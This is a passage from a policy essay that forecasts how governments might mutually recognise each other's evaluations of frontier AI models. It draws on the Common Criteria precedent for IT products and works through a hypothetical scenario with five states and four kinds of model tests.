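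Governments that do have access could still save money by recognising foreign assessments. An audit at AAL-1, the shallowest level, would cost about as much as an EAL4 product evaluation in UT Austin's undated figures, and a major change to the model could require another audit. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with AI institutes or similar bodies and argues that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders.

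Recognition is harder for AI models than for IT products because the test material is dangerous, results are short-lived and there is no agreed method. It is also more valuable, because some governments lack access to the models and repeating tests is expensive. The difficulties and the benefits fall largely on different governments. The United Kingdom would take the risk of sharing its test sets, while countries without an institute or early access would benefit most. About half of the Common Criteria members also issue no certificates, but they offer vendors a market, so the issuing countries have a reason to want their certificates recognised there. AISI sells nothing, so access to another country's market gives it less reason to share.

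## What the precedent predicts for the most dangerous capabilities

Suppose five hypothetical states decided to recognise each other's evaluations of AI models anyway, and copied their clauses from the agreements on IT products. Arden is home to the company with the most capable model and has a well-funded AI institute. Belmar has no such company, but its institute has tested models for longer than any other. Corvia has a small institute with good biologists, and Delland has a new one that can run published tests. Estria has no institute, so it would accept findings without issuing any.

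The five agree on these rules:

1. Following Article 2, a state gives a foreign finding the same weight as its own if the institute used a method that all five have accepted and needed no deeper access than AAL-1, the shallowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits.
2. Following Annex G.5, deeper tests also count, but only in fields with agreed methods and only from institutes that have proved their competence in that field.
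3. Following Article 3, a state may refuse any finding for a use that involves protecting classified information.
4. A finding that a model is dangerous counts at any depth. This rule has no model in the product agreements.

The company in Arden then develops a new model, and the institutes carry out four assessments.

| Assessment | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| Delland runs a public benchmark after release | All five states recognise the result |
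| Belmar tests the safeguards before release | The states recognise the result once they have a method and Belmar has qualified |
| Belmar runs a cyberattack test with the safeguards off | The states recognise an alarming result at once, and a reassuring one only from a qualified institute |
| Arden runs a biological test that draws on classified threat information | Each state decides for itself |

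### Four tests of one model

Delland's institute gives the released model a published set of questions about computer security. Any institute could do the same within days, so recognition spares Arden and Belmar very little work. Estria gains more, because a ministry that wants the model to draft replies to citizens' letters can treat Delland's score as its own. Estria's army may still refuse the score if it wants to put the model on a classified network.

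Belmar needs only the model's answers for the safeguards test, so the test is shallow enough for the general rule. But it fails the rule's other condition, because the five states have no accepted method. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

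The states could probably create one, because this test resembles a smart-card evaluation more than the other three do. In both, evaluators attack a defence and can record how hard the attack was. The states could keep a confidential catalogue of ways around safeguards and publish a guide that rates each attack by the time, skill and number of attempts it took. To qualify, Delland's institute would attack a model whose weaknesses Belmar's experts already knew.

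An annex to the 2010 SOG-IS agreement gives each country one vote. Admitting a certification body requires unanimity, and a single abstention blocks it. Most other decisions can pass on a second ballot if two-thirds of all members vote in favour. If the five states copied these rules, four of them could create a field for safeguards testing, but Arden could keep Delland's institute out of it by abstaining.

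Timing is another difficulty. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) treats evaluation results shared before a model's release as "high trust" information. It recommends that institutes withhold such results from the international network by default, though they might share them with particular allies. Otherwise, it warns, valuable information could reach competitors, and companies would then cooperate less. If Belmar followed this advice, Corvia would receive the result only after the model was on sale.

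Belmar then runs the model without safeguards against a simulated company network. If the model breaks in, the rule on dangerous findings applies however deep the test went. The depth matters when the model fails. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on direct evidence gathered over months. The reassuring result therefore needs to come from a qualified institute with deeper access.

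A qualified country may still be denied access. A certification body applying to join SOG-IS had to declare that it was not bound by any law or official order that would frustrate the agreement. Arden's institute might struggle to make that declaration, because its government could tell the company to withhold models from foreign testers, as the White House did in September 2026. Belmar would then remain qualified but have no model to test.

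In the biological test, Arden's institute writes questions based on intelligence about what a particular group has tried to make, and reports that the model could not help. Even if the institute needed only the model's answers, the other four states could not have accepted a method they had never seen, so the result falls outside the general rule.

If the general rule did cover the result, an exception copied word for word from Article 3 would not help Corvia. Article 3 applies when a government is choosing something to protect classified information. Here the secrets are in the test, and Corvia is deciding whether its population is in danger. The drafters would need a wider exception, perhaps for any decision about national security, and they would probably write one because Corvia would suffer the consequences if Arden's institute was wrong. The precedent therefore supports the fourth forecast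 through the likely motive for Article 3 rather than its wording.

### How the forecast depends on the cause of the ceiling

The forecast depends on why governments stopped recognising deeper evaluations of IT products. In the table, each row assumes that one cause is decisive.

| Decisive cause | Public benchmark | Safeguards test | Cyberattack test | Biological test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Recognised | Recognised among states that share attack methods | Stays national | Stays national |
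| Competence | Recognised from any approved institute | Recognised from institutes that qualify | Recognised from a few institutes | Recognised from very few institutes |
| Comparability | Recognised once the states agree on settings and scoring | Recognised after they agree on attacks and ratings | Recognised after they agree on a realistic test | Recognised last, if they can agree on a method at all |
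| National control | Recognised, but repeated when much depends on it | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated, even among close allies |

The evidence on IT products suggests that the ceiling on recognition comes from concerns about comparability and competence, and the exception for classified use from states' wish to keep national control. If the same causes operate for AI, the five states will recognise each other's benchmark results first, and safeguards tests once they have a shared method. Two or three of the states may accept each other's cyberattack tests, but all five will leave the biological test to each state.

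Secrecy may matter more for AI than it did for IT products, though. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) observes that shared methods could let countries build on each other's results, but also notes that some methods include techniques for getting a model to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks. To make their biological tests comparable, Arden and Belmar would have to show each other the material they most want to hide. European governments managed this kind of sharing for smart cards, where a leak would do less harm.

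Secrecy and national control would each lead us to expect Belmar to reject Arden's biological test result, so a rejection would not show which was responsible. Better technology might make the reason clear by letting Belmar check Arden's questions inside a secure computing environment without taking them away. If Belmar then accepted the result, secrecy had been the obstacle. If it was satisfied with the questions but still insisted on its own test, the reason was probably national control.

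### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a forecast for AI evaluations based on the Common Criteria ceiling or its exception for classified use. The closest proposal is in *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on how the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office could work together. It sorts the two bodies' tasks into four levels of engagement, from close collaboration to separate work. It places mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration, but evaluations that need sensitive information or access to the model under separation.

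This is close to the division that the five states would reach, and the brief arrives at it without using IT products as a model. That gives the forecast some independent support, but not much, because the brief mentions mutual recognition only in a single table entry and gives no procedure for it. The brief also sees more room for sharing than the precedent suggests. It says British work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations could help the AI Office, and could help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Where a whole test is too sensitive to coordinate, it recommends agreeing on the test's less sensitive parts.

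Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a sequence that fits the comparability explanation. Governments would first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Many countries are not ready for the last step. Of the 24 countries in their assessment, 14 had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international standards work and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Because this last indicator combines three abilities, some countries that fell short may already be able to recognise certificates.

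Other writers have used the history of security testing to think about AI, but without discussing recognition. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces computer security standards back to the 1960s, when several people began to use one machine at once and defence agencies wanted to keep their classified data from the other users. He calls testing against standards "at best a partial success" and expects its failures to be instructive for AI. RAND examined seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, as models for securing AI companies. Because these regimes are domestic, they provide little evidence about when one government will trust another.

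Baker's case study was one of eight that Microsoft commissioned. In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, the experts agree that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo. The Common Criteria members did scale theirs down, but it took five years, including the transition. If five states chose the wrong ceiling for AI and took as long to correct it, it would apply to several generations of models.

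Arms control offers a rival precedent, in which governments carry out the deepest examinations together, whereas under the Common Criteria those are the examinations they are least willing to accept from abroad. Belfield's proposed international agency follows the nuclear model, and Brundage and colleagues draw on arms-control verification for AAL-4, their deepest level. They think audits at that level may eventually be necessary to check that the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Such audits would probably need government involvement, and might need auditors from several countries.

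Recognition lets a state skip a test because it trusts the people who already did it, whereas arms-control inspectors look closely because their governments do not trust the other side. If two partners became rivals, they would stop recognising each other's findings, but they might have more reason to agree on joint inspections. Because the Common Criteria shows how partners behave, it is a poor guide to what rivals might accept.

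### Four possible outcomes

Broad recognition of shallow tests would be the easiest outcome to negotiate. UK AISI reports that the international network's guidance already covers settings and scoring, the two things institutes most need to align when they run the same benchmark. But a minister might mistake a recognised shallow test for a finding of safety. Suppose an institute finds only that a model does badly on questions about viruses when asked in the ordinary way. An official in Estria who learns that five governments recognise the test could easily conclude that the model is harmless.

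Recognition would make this mistake more likely by giving a weak result official standing in five countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 only as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and want AAL-2 soon for the most advanced models. An arrangement that stopped at AAL-1 would therefore spread results that they consider too weak for the models of greatest concern. Each finding could list the abilities that the institute did not test, as a Common Criteria report lists the threats that a product does not counter, but this would help only if the decision-maker read the list. The states could reduce the danger further by refusing to recognise shallow tests as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

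They might prefer to start with a low ceiling and raise it as trust grew. The history of the Common Criteria is discouraging, because its general ceiling has only moved down.

Small groups for particular fields would address competence and comparability together, as SOG-IS did for smart cards. Safeguards testing looks like the best candidate, followed by cyberattack testing. But such groups cannot supply their own models. Belmar and Corvia could write excellent methods and examine each other's evaluators thoroughly, and still depend on Arden and its company for every unreleased model. Smart-card chip makers brought their chips to the laboratories because they needed certificates to sell them. An AI company that can sell its model without a foreign evaluation does not have that reason to submit it.

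Members of such a group could also share one another's mistakes. Thurnherr warns that institutes which avoid all duplication could create a research "monoculture", and argues that several institutes should examine some results and methods. The EUCLEAK flaw suggests that even experienced evaluators can miss the same problem.

Organised second evaluations would reduce that risk. Arden would run its biological test, and Belmar would then test the same model with its own questions. The other three states would rely on the two results, much as most EU governments rely on encryption products that two other governments have evaluated. The joint British and American reports of 2024 came fairly close to this, although no third government committed to relying on them. For the most dangerous capabilities, this seems a better use of a second institute than recognition, because two sets of questions may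 uncover an ability that one set would miss.

This plan may take too long. An approved encryption device can stay in use for 20 years, so a government can wait for a second evaluation, but Arden's company might release its next model before Belmar had finished testing this one. Every additional tester is also another possible source of a leak, which Thurnherr and colleagues give as a reason for keeping sensitive pre-release tests separate. Belmar could start its test at the same time as Arden and write its questions without Arden's intelligence, but it would still need early access to the model.

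The five states might also sign no agreement. Even the Common Criteria members have found recognition hard to maintain. A former director of the American scheme, NIAP, told ActiveCyber (2026) that mutual recognition had been the "number one challenge" there. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports that 45.90% of survey participants agreed that the countries where they sold their products lacked mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates. One participant complained that the American scheme kept products on its list for two years and Canada's for five. If governments struggle to satisfy vendors after two decades with a common standard, they may see little point in attempting mutual recognition for AI.

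But Estria would still depend on foreign findings without an arrangement, so states in its position would keep asking for one. They might get an agreement that required the testing states to share their findings but left each state free to judge them for itself.

For the rest of this decade, governments seem by far most likely to make their own decisions where biological tests draw on classified information. The main alternative is second evaluations between close allies. A small group of countries could plausibly recognise each other's tests of safeguards or cyberattack capabilities, provided the countries where the developers are based take part. Governments may formally recognise shallow foreign tests within a few years, but this would change little for the capabilities they fear most.

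### Events that would support or refute the forecasts

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad recognition of shallow tests | By the end of 2028, members of the international network publish a list of tests that they will not repeat | Institutes agree on settings and scoring but keep rerunning each other's benchmarks |
| Small groups by field | Governments agree on a rating guide for attacks on safeguards, or let foreign experts follow a test in order to judge the institute | An institute passes such a check, and its partners still repeat its tests in full |
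| Organised second evaluations | Two governments test the same unreleased model, and a third says publicly that it relied on both | Companies or their home governments repeatedly refuse access to the second institute |
| No arrangement | By the end of 2028, Canada and the United Kingdom are still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations | A government accepts a foreign finding as meeting one of its own legal requirements |

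A new joint statement about standards would be weak evidence, because governments have issued several without promising to accept anyone's results. A legal requirement that a foreign test could satisfy would be much stronger evidence, since it would give companies a reason to ask for recognition. The EU is a natural place to look for one, because its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

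A refusal without any complaint about quality would support the national-control explanation. The American restriction of September 2026 was such a refusal, though it concerned access to models. If the United States imposed a similar restriction after the two countries had agreed on methods and checked each other's evaluators, the restriction would be hard to attribute to poor comparability or doubts about competence.

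The whole forecast would be wrong if governments formally accepted each other's classified biological tests while still repeating each other's public benchmarks. It would also be in doubt if a large and varied group, such as the ten members of the international network, began recognising reassuring results from deep tests without first agreeing on a method.

If close intelligence partners secretly accepted each other's biological findings, outsiders might notice only indirect signs, such as a government restricting a model soon after an ally tested it, without announcing any test of its own.
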